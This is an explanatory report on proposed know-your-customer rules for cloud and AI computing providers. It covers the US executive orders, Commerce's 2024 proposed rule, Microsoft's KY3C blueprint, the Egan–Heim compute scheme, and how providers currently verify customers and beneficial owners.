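# Cloud customer checks and proposed know-your-customer duties for AI computing

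## Know-your-customer rules and the proposals for AI computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, judge how risky each one is, and watch for suspicious activity. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Since 2021 the US government, Microsoft and some researchers have proposed similar rules for cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. The proposals were first meant to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American machines. In 2023 a second aim was added, which was to let the government see who is using rented machines to train powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models.

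### Renting a computer

A cloud company sells time on computers that it keeps in large buildings called data centres. Someone who wants to run a website, for example, signs up on the company's site with an email address and a card number, chooses a machine by its processing power and memory, and has it running a few minutes later. The customer usually gets a share of a bigger machine, which may be in another country. They can install almost any software on their share, pay for the hours it runs, and can delete it the same day.

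Renting out basic computing resources is known in the trade as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a legal definition, reproduced in the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). It covers products, including free trials, that provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and let the customer run software "that is not predefined". The software condition matters most because it distinguishes renting a machine from using a finished program such as web email (software as a service) or a ready-made kit for building applications (platform as a service). Customers who can run any software can also use the service to attack other people's networks.

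The best-known sellers, or providers, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, all of them very large, but many small hosting firms sell the same kind of service. Users may also buy through a reseller, a firm that opens an account with a provider and sells the capacity on to its own customers. The provider then knows the reseller but may know nothing about the user. Commerce's term "foreign reseller" covers any non-US person who resells an American provider's service, while an American reseller counts as a provider itself.

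Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) reports that the processing power used for training, known as compute, had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010. Few developers can afford to build and run data centres on that scale, so most rent computing power from cloud providers. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes a supercomputer in Iowa that the company built for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in AI training.

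A cloud customer may be a stranger paying by card or a company, such as OpenAI, for which the provider has built a data center. Anonymity is a serious problem with the first kind of customer but hardly one with the second. Much of the disagreement about know-your-customer (KYC) rules for computing arises because people write rules with one kind in mind that also apply to the other.

### The banking model

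Microsoft summarizes a bank's know-your-customer (KYC) duty as three tasks. The bank first verifies the customer's identity, for example by checking a person's passport or a company's registration papers. It then builds a risk profile, since a newly formed trading company with an unexplained source of funds needs more attention than a corner bakery. Finally, it monitors transactions for changes, such as the bakery starting to wire large sums abroad.

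In American law these tasks come from the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act. Egan and Heim divide them further: a financial institution must run a customer identification program (CIP), assess risk, look more closely at customers it judges riskier, identify the beneficial owners (the individuals who ultimately own or control a company), keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury, enforces these requirements. Bank KYC therefore supplies information to government investigators as well as protecting the bank.

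The banking rules have a mixed record, as Egan and Heim acknowledge, though they want to copy them. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, but so did evasion. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring, which Congress has since made a crime. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, but the burden is generally agreed to be large.

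Banks' customer checks also follow international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 governments founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that member countries write into their own law, and it lists the countries that fail to do so. No comparable body sets standards for checks on cloud customers, so a hacker or an AI developer who wants to avoid American checks can look for a provider in another country.

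Cloud providers also see less of what their customers do than banks do, which matters for the proposals. A bank must know the amount, date and payee of a payment to make it. A cloud provider knows how many machines a customer rents, of what type, for how long and how they connect to each other, because it has to supply and bill for them. It does not need to know what the software on them does, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Egan and Heim add that running a finished AI model for many users can take intensive computing, just as training one does, so heavy use alone does not show what the computing is for. Bank-style transaction monitoring therefore transfers badly to the cloud, though identity checks transfer fairly easily.

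Cloud customers can also replace a closed account much faster than bank customers can. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, made this speed central to its case in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Foreign hackers use rented American machines to steal data or attack infrastructure, then move to new machines before investigators catch up. If they rented through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of who they were. A bank customer who loses an account must pass another bank's checks to open a new one, while a cloud customer may need only a new email address and a working card. The card suggests that a bank once accepted someone as a customer, but it doesn't show that the same person is using the machine.

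Cloud providers have one advantage over banks because they can switch off a customer's rented computing, while money that has left an account is hard to recover. A chip that has gone abroad cannot be recalled. Egan and Heim emphasize the ability to switch off access because they think governments can control cloud access more precisely than a ban on chip sales allows.

When Egan and Heim wrote in October 2023, American cloud providers were not legally required to verify their customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

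### The proposals, 2021 to 2024

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which dealt with hacking. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign persons who open or hold accounts, and to keep records about them. It also directed the Secretary to provide for exemptions, for instance for providers that follow good security practice against abuse, and for restrictions on foreign customers or whole countries that are a persistent source of attacks.

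An executive order of this kind instructs the government, and only a final regulation could impose duties on cloud providers, large or small. The president relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat restrict transactions with foreigners. The emergency here concerned "malicious cyber-enabled activities" by persons wholly or substantially outside the United States. This is why everything Commerce later drafted covers only foreign customers and always gives cyber attack as the danger. A duty to check American customers as well would probably need a different legal basis, most likely an act of Congress, which is the basis for the banks' duty.

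Commerce began on 24 September 2021 by publishing an advance notice, a document in which an agency seeks views before drafting a rule. It received 21 comments. According to the Bureau's summary, many commenters wanted a broad definition of "provider" to catch as much hostile activity as possible, while others wanted a narrow one that left out companies selling only software or platforms. Most wanted the government to weigh costs against benefits. Some doubted that identity checks would work at all, since capable hackers know how to get past them.

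The **Microsoft blueprint**, published on 25 May 2023, took customer checks meant to counter hacking and applied them to AI. It is a corporate policy paper with a foreword by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and has no legal force. In it, Microsoft told governments how it thought they should regulate AI. The company had a stake in those rules because it rents out computing, sells access to AI models, and supplied the machines on which OpenAI trained its GPT models.

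Microsoft adapted the three banking tasks into what it called KY3C: know your cloud, know your customer, know your content. A different party would be responsible for each part.

"Know your cloud" applies to the developer of a powerful AI model, who would have to know, and choose properly, the data centre in which the model runs. In practice this means one with a government licence. "Know your customer" applies to whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the model's developer, the maker of an application built on the model, or the cloud operator. Microsoft wanted this for "sensitive uses" in particular, and left open who should collect and keep the customer data. The customer in this part of KY3C is the person who gets access to the model, while in the other four documents it is the one who rents the machines.

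"Know your content" means that people should be able to tell from a label or other mark when an AI system has made a video or recording. The rule concerns AI output and does not involve identifying customers. It has no counterpart in banking, where the know-your-customer duty concerns clients, so it does not belong in a comparison of customer checks.

Microsoft proposed that a new regulator should license highly capable AI models, with requirements such as advance notice of large training runs (those using enough compute to train a model above a set size) and testing by outside experts before release. To enforce this, the regulator would also license data centres. Operators would qualify by meeting technical standards on cybersecurity, physical security and safety, and possibly by complying with export controls. They would then have to protect the models from theft and attack, check customers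 in some cases, help with export controls, and be able to intervene if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure went wrong. Their customer checks could help the regulator confirm that a developer held the right licences. Microsoft also suggested that operators report computing use that looks like a large training run, which is the closest the blueprint comes to a duty on those who rent out machines.

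Microsoft's blueprint is inconsistent about which data centres the licence would cover. Some passages include data centres where developers build models as well as those where they run them, while others mention only "testing or deployment". A regulator interested in training runs would need the wider version. Microsoft says that a licence holder need not be a large cloud company and that a developer could build its own qualifying data centre. But a licence with demanding security standards would be easier for Microsoft to obtain than for a small host.

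The **Egan–Heim scheme** of October 2023 is the fullest attempt to apply bank KYC to AI computing. It too has no legal force, because it is a research paper with recommendations to the US government. The scheme was meant to let the government know who was developing the most capable models, for reasons of public safety, and to close a gap in export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips by renting them.

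They proposed thorough checks on very few customers. The checks would apply only above a threshold of total compute, which they suggested setting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and argued that a threshold at that level would affect only a handful of models and only providers large enough to bear the cost. Those providers would have to meet all the banking requirements, including checking company documents, identifying beneficial owners, monitoring customers over time and reporting to the government those who match a "high-risk" profile. An office in the Commerce Department would run the scheme with industry's help. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access because it would push Chinese firms towards other suppliers and leave the United States with less business and less visibility.

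Egan and Heim accept that the scheme would miss anything below the compute threshold. Some smaller, more specialised models already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons in 2023, and these take little compute to train. The scheme would also miss a hacker renting one cheap machine, the kind of customer Trump's order was meant to address.

President Joe Biden signed **Executive Order 14110**, a long order on AI, on 30 October 2023. Two short passages concern cloud customers. In them, Biden directed Commerce to propose rules requiring providers to report to the government when a foreign person deals with them to train a large AI model "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers check the identity of foreign customers and report such training runs. Commerce was to set the technical conditions for counting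 a model as large. Like its 2021 predecessor, the order placed duties on the department, and providers would have none until a regulation followed. It drew on the same emergency powers, which is presumably why Biden framed a general concern about AI as a concern about hacking.

Commerce's 2024 proposed rule, which the Bureau published on 29 January, was meant to carry out both orders at once. Each American provider would have to keep a written CIP for its foreign customers and make sure its foreign resellers did the same. A provider with a good enough program against abuse could ask for an exemption from the identity checks. Providers would also have to report foreign customers' large training runs, and the Secretary could bar or restrict particular foreign customers or customers from particular countries. According to the Bureau's announcement, the 2021 comments helped shape the rule, which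 is consistent with how industry and the public understand IaaS.

The rule differs from the Egan–Heim scheme mainly in breadth. Egan and Heim would closely examine a few very large customers, wherever they come from, while the Commerce rule would require cloud providers to identify every foreign customer, including free-trial users, and to report when one of them trains a large model. The Commerce rule is the only one of the five documents written as a regulation that could have become law.

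### The fate of the 2024 proposed rule

A proposed rule is not binding. The agency must take and consider public comments before it issues a final rule, and it may change the proposal or never finalize it. The comment period for this rule closed on 29 April 2024, according to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Commenters from outside the computing industry included Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In their *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they supported the identity-check requirement "despite its limitations" and asked the Bureau to delay the monitoring of AI training until American allies had adopted matching rules.

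In December 2024 the rule was still on the Bureau's list of planned work, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two executive orders behind the rule. That order had included the instruction to collect reports on AI training and to make providers responsible for their foreign resellers' customer checks.

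Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in his first term, is still in force. The 2025 notice continuing the cyber emergency listed both that order and Biden's, but recorded only Biden's as revoked (Trump administration, 2025). A March 2026 notice again listed the 2021 order among the measures taken under the emergency (Federal Register, 2026). The Commerce Department therefore still has instructions to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers.

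The Department of Commerce does not seem to have acted on its proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud providers. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, but that entry is based on a copy of the document from March 2025. No final rule or notice of withdrawal has come to light since. As of December 2026, the proposal appears to be formally pending but inactive, though an agency can drop a rule from its plans with little formality. Some customer checks have meanwhile become binding under a chip export rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters are expected to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026).

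### Comparing the proposals with current practice

Even a dormant proposal is useful, because it lists concrete duties that can be compared with what providers already do. Providers already perform some duties for every customer, such as counting the hours each one uses on each chip, which they need for billing. They perform others only for some customers. A provider signing a large contract often knows from the start how much computing the customer will use, while one serving a customer who pays by the hour finds out only as the hours add up. Other duties are new, as was the proposed duty to tell the Commerce Department that a foreign customer is training a large AI model. New duties cost the most to introduce, and they are the only ones that give anyone new information.

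Sorting duties in this way relies largely on what providers say about their own practices, and they had incentives to shape those accounts. When Commerce asked in 2021 how companies verified their customers, commenters replied that there was no uniform set of data, but that companies normally required an email address and a payment method. This is plausible, and anyone can test it by opening an account. It would also help a company argue that full identity checks would be expensive. A company hoping for an exemption has the opposite incentive, to describe its existing controls against abuse as thorough, and many of the 2021 commenters hoped that following a set of best practices would spare them the cost of compliance.

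Neither kind of statement is an audit, and the Bureau's summary of the 2021 comments does not name the source of most of the views it reports, which makes it even harder to compare a claim with the interests of the company making it. Outsiders can check some claims against sign-up pages, published terms of service and technical documentation. Other claims, such as how often a provider's fraud team catches one customer posing as several, depend on internal records that outsiders do not see, so the provider's word is often the only evidence.

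## Identifying customers and checking who they are

To identify its customers, a cloud provider has to ask them for details and check that the details are true. Under Commerce's 2024 proposed rule, which applied only to foreign customers, providers would also have had to work out which customers were foreign. Providers already collect most of the details Commerce wanted, but they check few of them and usually have no evidence of a customer's nationality.

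### Opening an account today

When a web designer in Lisbon signs up for a server to host a client's site, she enters an email address and a card number, and usually her name, billing address and phone number. She will probably have the server before any employee of the provider has looked at her application. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all accept customers this way, as do many small hosts, though their forms differ.

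The provider checks some of these details automatically. It typically sends a code to her email address, and often another to her phone, for her to enter. It also asks the bank that issued her card to approve it, sometimes with a small temporary charge. But anyone who can read the mailbox can enter the code, and she may have created the mailbox that morning. The bank's approval shows that the card works, and may show that the security code or postcode matches, but banks often don't compare the name. In its *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, lists stolen payment credentials first among the ways criminals can get past identity checks.

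Providers have reason to check some sign-ups more closely, because people with stolen cards run up bills that nobody pays. Some hosts ask customers who look suspicious for a photograph of a passport or identity card. These checks are meant to catch people who won't pay, so a foreign intelligence officer who gives a false name but pays every bill on time would not look suspicious to the billing department.

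A logistics company in Toronto that wants to move all its records to the cloud might negotiate a contract over several months, during which the provider's salespeople meet its staff. The contract has to name the legal party, so the provider learns the company's registered name, its address and where it is incorporated. The provider will probably send a monthly invoice instead of charging a card. This amounts to lending the company money, so the provider's finance department has a good reason to look up the company's registration and credit record. By the end, the provider can be fairly sure that the company exists and can pay, though it may still not know who owns it.

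In both cases the provider checks customers only enough to make sure it gets paid, so it checks those with the largest bills most closely and barely checks a hacker renting one cheap machine.

American sanctions law already gives providers another reason to ask for a customer's name and country. American companies may not do business with people on the Treasury's sanctions lists, and they usually comply by comparing customers' names with the lists. This check can fail if a customer enters an inaccurate name.

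Small hosts often know less than this. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) is a trade body whose members include cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, most of them small or medium-sized. It told Commerce that the company that owns the machines may have no reason to hold contact or payment details for the person using them. A reseller may deal with the customer and take the payment, and resellers guard their customer lists as a commercial asset.

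The Coalition also objected to a passage about the abuse deterrence program (ADP), which could earn a provider an exemption from the identity checks. The program had to consider suspicious "personally identifiable information or identity evidence" as a warning sign. The Coalition argued that Commerce was assuming providers collect such evidence in the ordinary course of business, which would bring back all the difficulties of the identity checks. The objection suggests that its members did not routinely keep copies of customers' identity documents. But the Coalition wanted Commerce to withdraw the whole rule, so it had an incentive to stress how little its members hold. Its account of resellers is still easy to believe, because it follows from the way they sell the service.

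### The details Commerce wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposed rule would require a provider's Customer Identification Program (CIP) to include collecting a minimum set of details from any potential foreign customer before opening an account. The draft regulation lists these details.

An individual had to give a full legal name. A business had to give its business name and every other name it was known to use or to have used. Sign-up forms already ask for a name, but not necessarily a legal one, so a designer might have entered only the name of her studio. Most forms don't ask for former names, which would presumably help an investigator recognise a company that had lost one account and come back under another name.

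For the address field, an individual had to supply a residential or business street address, or a US military post office box if they had neither, and the locations from which they would use the service. A company had to give its principal place of business, the locations of use, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was organized, and the names of its beneficial owners. Providers already have billing addresses, and a negotiated contract will normally record where the company is incorporated. The locations of use are a new question and a hard one to answer, since a designer may work in cafés and on trains, and a logistics company may have staff logging in from a dozen countries.

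Commerce wanted providers to record each customer's "means and source" of payment. The draft listed a card number, an account number, a customer or transaction identifier, a cryptocurrency wallet address, or equivalent information for other kinds of payment. Many online businesses leave card numbers with a payment processor and keep only a reference to them. The list seems to allow for this, since an identifier would lead an investigator to the processor. Providers have no payment details to record for customers who don't pay, yet the rule covered free trials, and some providers give away whole services. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, filed in April 2024 by a trade body whose members include major cloud companies, mentions free protection against floods of hostile traffic and free security certificates.

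Commerce's draft covers the email address and telephone number in one line each. Commerce did not ask whether the phone was registered in the customer's name or how long the customer had used the email address.

The last item was the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Providers necessarily see these addresses, because they need them to send replies, and commonly log them. Commerce's draft lists them among the things a provider must obtain before opening an account, although no one could have accessed the account by then. The same clause ties them to "ongoing verification", so the sensible reading is that the provider would keep a log for as long as the account was open. The log would be long for a company whose software connects to its account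 automatically, thousands of times a day.

The White House's 2021 order included a national identification number in its list of possible records, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Bureau left it out of the cloud rule after public feedback because it judged that verifying such numbers would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish identity. The rule's list also omits date of birth. American banks must obtain both from individual customers, though their list otherwise overlaps a good deal with the cloud rule's. The omissions made the cloud rule easier to comply with but also weaker, because a name and street address often fail to single out one person, particularly if the address is out of date.

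The Bureau believed that many providers and their foreign resellers "already collect this information from their customers". This is probably true of the large providers and most of the fields. But the 2021 commenters had confirmed only that providers collect email addresses and payment methods, so the evidence the Bureau reported covers two of the six fields. In 2024 the Bureau also asked whether resellers currently request identifying information from their customers, which suggests it did not know.

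### How a provider would check them

Besides collecting customers' details, the customer identification program (CIP) had to contain procedures that would give the provider "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The procedures had to fit the provider's size, its products, the ways customers open accounts and the resulting risks. Providers could verify identity through documents, other means or both.

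In a document check, the customer supplies a document and the provider decides whether it is genuine. The designer might send a photograph of her Portuguese identity card, and the logistics company a certificate of incorporation. Commerce let each provider choose which documents to accept, but the provider had to name them in its CIP and explain how it would tell a valid one from a fake.

ITIF argued in 2021 that most cloud companies were not equipped to check their customers' identities. It wrote that few countries had widely available electronic identification, so staff would have to inspect documents from all over the world remotely and by hand, in many languages. This overstated the difficulty of checking individuals, because specialist firms were already selling software that reads a photographed passport and compares the picture with the customer's face, and online banks were using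 it. The argument was stronger for companies, because business registrations vary widely in format, while passports follow an international standard.

Alternatively, a provider can compare what the customer has typed with information from another source. It might look for the designer's name and address in a credit agency's records, for example, or look up the logistics company in the Canadian business register. The customer need not send anything. The Bureau required a provider to describe its methods, and asked for comments on whether it should make specific methods compulsory, "such as email or payment verification".

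If an emailed code and an approved card are enough to verify identity, the designer has already passed, and the rule would have changed very little for people like her. Otherwise, almost every provider would have needed a new system. The draft gives some support to both readings. It let providers verify customers with the information they had collected and required them to take risk into account, so a light check on a small account might have passed. But the provider also had to form a belief about the customer's true identity, and an emailed code gives it no reason to believe that the name on the account is real. The stricter reading therefore seems better, at least for accounts that could be used to do serious damage.

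The Coalition complained that a provider could not know in advance which reading the government would adopt. Because civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, it expected careful companies to demand documents from everybody, even for a service with very little computing power. Commerce raised a possible solution when it asked whether to refer to the digital identity guidelines of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The version then in force set levels of assurance that ranged from accepting whatever people claimed about themselves to inspecting their documents in person. A rule that matched those levels to types of account would have told small hosts what they had to do. The Bureau also asked about digital identification and technologies that confirm a person's details while revealing less personal information.

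For cases where the provider could not verify a customer, the CIP also had to set out when the provider would refuse to open an account, what the customer could do while the checks were under way, when the provider would close an account after the checks failed, and how a legitimate customer could correct the problem. The last provision matters because honest people can fail identity checks, for instance when someone else has already used their details.

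The draft was not quite consistent about timing. It required providers to have procedures for verifying a customer "prior to opening the Account", but it also let them allow some use before verification was complete, with restricted permissions or closer monitoring. The Bureau asked for comments on whether to permit this at all. The answer matters a great deal to a business that rents out machines by the minute. The designer might accept a small server now and a larger one after the checks, but if she had to wait three days for any server, she could go to a host outside the United States.

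A provider that tried and failed to identify a customer could have let them keep renting machines under "additional monitoring" instead of closing the account, as long as its written procedures explained when it would do so.

The provider had to keep records of the identifying details, the methods and results of the checks, and how it had resolved any significant discrepancy, for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. If it had relied on a document, it could keep either a copy or a description. This partly answers another of ITIF's worries, that hackers would break into cloud companies to steal scanned passports, since a company could keep descriptions instead of scans. The provider also had to check periodically that the information was still accurate, whereas today a customer may hear nothing until her card expires.

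### Deciding who is foreign

All of this applied only to foreign customers, whom Commerce defined as anyone who was not a US person. A US person was an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident, an entity organized under American law (including its foreign branches), or any person located in the United States. The designer is foreign in Lisbon, but if she spends a month in Boston, she appears to be a US person while she is there. An American who shares her Lisbon flat is a US person in both places. A Delaware company is a US person even if a foreigner owns all of it, although the foreign owner would bring the account back within the rule.

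None of the fields on the list records citizenship. The addresses and IP logs indicate only a location, as does the payment card, whose first digits identify the bank that issued it. This hardly matters for customers who say they are abroad, because a provider can treat them all as foreign and breaks no rule if it checks an American unnecessarily. It matters more for customers who say they are in the United States, because some of them are lying and Commerce most wanted to find those customers.

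The draft required providers to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone claiming to be a US person. An account was exempt from the rest of the rule only if the provider had verified, by the same methods it would use for foreigners, that the customer and all the beneficial owners were US persons. But the Bureau wrote in its introduction to the draft that providers would not have to verify the identity of customers whose accounts were opened by or for a US person. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a provider would need to verify customers' identities to learn which of them were US persons.

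ITIF had raised this problem in 2021, more than two years before the draft appeared. It wrote that if domestic customers did not have to prove they were domestic, a foreign customer could avoid the requirements by claiming to be domestic. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and CCIA repeated the argument in 2024, and the Coalition added that Commerce had not assured providers that they could rely on a customer's own answer. All three organisations opposed the rule, but the text of the draft shows that their shared argument is correct.

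CCIA therefore argued that a rule that in practice forced providers to collect and keep information about purely American customers would go beyond the emergency powers Congress had granted. The government might reply that it can't regulate foreign customers without sorting them from domestic ones. No court has decided the question.

The Bureau asked whether the fields on its list would let providers tell foreign customers from others and, if not, what else they might need. It also asked whether providers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. Deletion would ease privacy concerns, but a provider might want to keep the data to show an inspector that it had made the check.

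As an inexpensive compromise, a provider could accept a customer as American if the card, phone number, billing address and IP address were all American, and investigate only when they disagreed. This would be quick and would catch careless foreigners, but careful ones could buy stolen American card details and connect through a machine in Ohio. Location data is weak evidence about people who are trying to disguise their location. CCIA pointed to Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, which took over other people's routers and other devices and used them to hide its attacks.

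### The two compared

The table compares the draft's requirements with ordinary practice for the two kinds of customer. "Already collected" means that providers normally have the information and, where relevant, some independent support for it. Practice varies, especially among small hosts, so the entries describe what is usual for a paying customer who deals directly with the provider.

| What the 2024 proposed rule required | Individual paying by card | Company with a negotiated contract |
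|---|---|---|
| Legal name | Collected but not verified | Already collected, and usually checked against a register |
| Other names used in business | New | New |
| Street address | Collected but not verified, apart from a possible postcode match | Already collected |
| Locations from which the customer will use the service | New | New |
| Jurisdiction where the company is organized | Does not apply | Already collected |
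| Means and source of payment | Already collected; the bank confirms that the card works | Already collected |
| Email address | Already collected; a code confirms that the customer can read it | Already collected |
| Telephone number | Collected by many providers; a code may confirm that it works | Already collected |
| IP addresses, with date and time of access | Already collected in part; keeping every entry for the required period would often be new | The same |
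| Evidence of whether the customer is a US person | New | New for the owners; the contract normally shows where the company is organized |

The company's column has fewer gaps, but it describes a small minority of accounts. The designer's column is more typical, and in it the provider accepted without checking the two details that would identify her, her name and address.

### What the companies told Commerce

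Commerce has asked the industry about identity checks twice. The first consultation, on the 2021 executive order, closed on 25 October 2021. The second, on the 2024 proposed rule, drew nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman of the trade news service Inside Cybersecurity.

Microsoft and Google Cloud asked Commerce to pull back, almost certainly in the first round of comments. Inside Cybersecurity's report on their comments, *Cloud service providers argue for 'risk-based approach' to prevent abuse*, is undated, but it refers to a "Trump era proposal" and covers only the 2021 order. The two companies argued that they had already introduced measures against abuse and intrusion that met the government's aims. This was the closest the large providers came to saying they already did what was proposed, but they claimed only to prevent abuse, not to know who their customers were.

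Microsoft also objected to relying on providers to "verify national identity", citing the sophistication of attackers and existing constraints. If "national identity" meant national identity numbers, Commerce met the objection by leaving them out of its 2024 draft. If it meant a customer's nationality, the objection still stood, because the draft required providers to establish nationality without the numbers, one of the few pieces of evidence that would have helped.

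Microsoft also objected to the second version. Its filing of 29 April 2024 asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and limit the data to what would be most useful, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). Less than a year earlier, the Microsoft blueprint had recommended customer checks for sensitive uses of AI. The two positions are compatible because the blueprint did not propose collecting data on every foreigner who rents an ordinary server.

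Amazon Web Services argued that the proposed rule would fail to meet its national security objectives and might drive customers to foreign providers or to less secure computers on their own premises. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, also reported that the company wanted Commerce to clarify the draft. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Amazon and Google, called the identity checks "overly burdensome" and not sufficiently targeted, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*.

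These complaints are indirect and inconclusive evidence that identity checks were not yet routine. A company that already verified its foreign customers' identities would find it hard to explain why a duty to do so would be a heavy burden or would send those customers elsewhere. But the rule also involved reporting to the government, and a foreign customer might leave over that alone.

Where the trade bodies described existing safeguards, these dealt with abuse rather than identity. CCIA mentioned procedures for handling abuse reports and "blackbox monitoring", which means watching how a system behaves from outside without looking at what runs on it. The Coalition referred to its members' long experience with programs that detect fraud and abuse. Such measures may work well, but whether they could replace identity checks is a separate question. A provider can use them to detect misuse of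 an account, but not to identify who is behind it.

Providers already collect most of the data that Commerce proposed to require, and Commerce itself thought so. The exceptions are locations of use, former business names, lengthy access logs, and data on customers who pay nothing or come through a reseller. A provider could collect the first two by adding a couple of boxes to a form. Data on a reseller's customers is harder to get because it belongs to another company that does not want to share it.

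Cloud providers do not ordinarily verify who their customers are. They check that a payment card works and that someone reads the emails, and they verify companies when a large contract is at stake. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) said that most cloud providers were not equipped to check identity documents effectively, and suggested that government and industry draw up a roadmap for verifying cloud customers. ITIF opposed the rule and so had reason to emphasize the difficulty, but its call for a roadmap suggests that the industry was not already verifying its customers.

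ITIF, CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers could identify foreign customers only by checking everyone. They were right about the draft as written. To comply, a provider would have had to confirm the identity of a customer in Ohio, using a driving licence or a credit agency's records, before it could decide that the rule did not apply to her.

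## Finding out who owns and controls a company customer

Confirming that a company exists does not show who owns or controls it. A Singapore firm applying for an account could send a certificate of incorporation that matches the name, number and address in Singapore's official register, yet receive its money and instructions from another country. The registered address may belong to an agent that sets up and administers hundreds of companies. The agent's employees may be serving as directors, and the firm's only shareholder may be a second company formed elsewhere by another agent.

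Most people who arrange their affairs this way have ordinary reasons, such as tax, inheritance or a joint venture with a foreign partner. But a government or a blacklisted company can do the same without forging anything. Commerce had already faced this problem with chip exports. In October 2023 it extended its licence requirements to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The aim was to stop firms from those countries buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023).

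### The owners Commerce wanted named

The 2024 proposed rule would have required providers to verify the beneficial owners of any entity with an account. The Department of Commerce (2024) briefly argued that this followed from the 2021 order, which told providers to verify foreign persons and defined a person as "an individual or entity". This legal argument is weak, because a duty to check an entity doesn't imply a duty to check the people who own it. The practical case is much stronger, since a foreign hacker could otherwise avoid the checks by forming a company.

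The draft regulation, in AGORA's copy, defines a beneficial owner as an individual who "exercises substantial control over a customer" or "owns or controls at least 25 percent of the ownership interests of a customer". An individual means a natural person, so a company, investment fund or ministry cannot be a beneficial owner, however many shares it holds.

The 25 per cent condition sets a numerical threshold, but Commerce left "substantial control" undefined and asked for comments on what it should mean. A chief executive would presumably qualify. An investor who can veto the budget might too, as might a lender who can replace the board if the company misses a payment. Providers would have had to decide such cases themselves.

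The draft then required the provider to collect the same minimum details about each foreign beneficial owner as about the account holder, including means of payment, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. Some of these details make no sense for an owner. For example, a retired founder who still holds 30 per cent of a logistics company doesn't pay its cloud bill and has probably never logged in. The provider also had to verify each owner's identity and require the company to report any new beneficial owner, who would go through the same procedure.

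Providers would have had to ask American companies too, to rule out foreign owners.

### The same question at the bank

Commerce's definition resembles the anti-money-laundering rules that financial institutions follow under the Bank Secrecy Act, as an article in the National Law Review notes. Since May 2018, the Treasury's customer due diligence rule has required American banks to ask most companies that open accounts to name each individual who owns 25 per cent or more, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for running the business. That comes to five people at most, because no more than four can own a quarter each, but the cloud draft put no limit on the number of people with substantial control.

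The bank rule is workable because it exempts listed companies and several kinds of regulated business, and because it lets a bank rely on what a company says about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. The bank checks that the named person exists, usually from a passport or driving licence, but does not have to prove that this person owns the shares. The cloud draft had no such exemptions and did not let providers rely on the customer's answer in this way.

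Banks and investigators briefly had the prospect of a second source. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small American companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A beneficial owner was anyone with substantial control or 25 per cent ownership, the same test Commerce later used, and FinCEN's regulation defined substantial control at length. A domestic company formed in 2024 had 90 days to file, according to eCFR's *Reports of beneficial ownership information* (2024).

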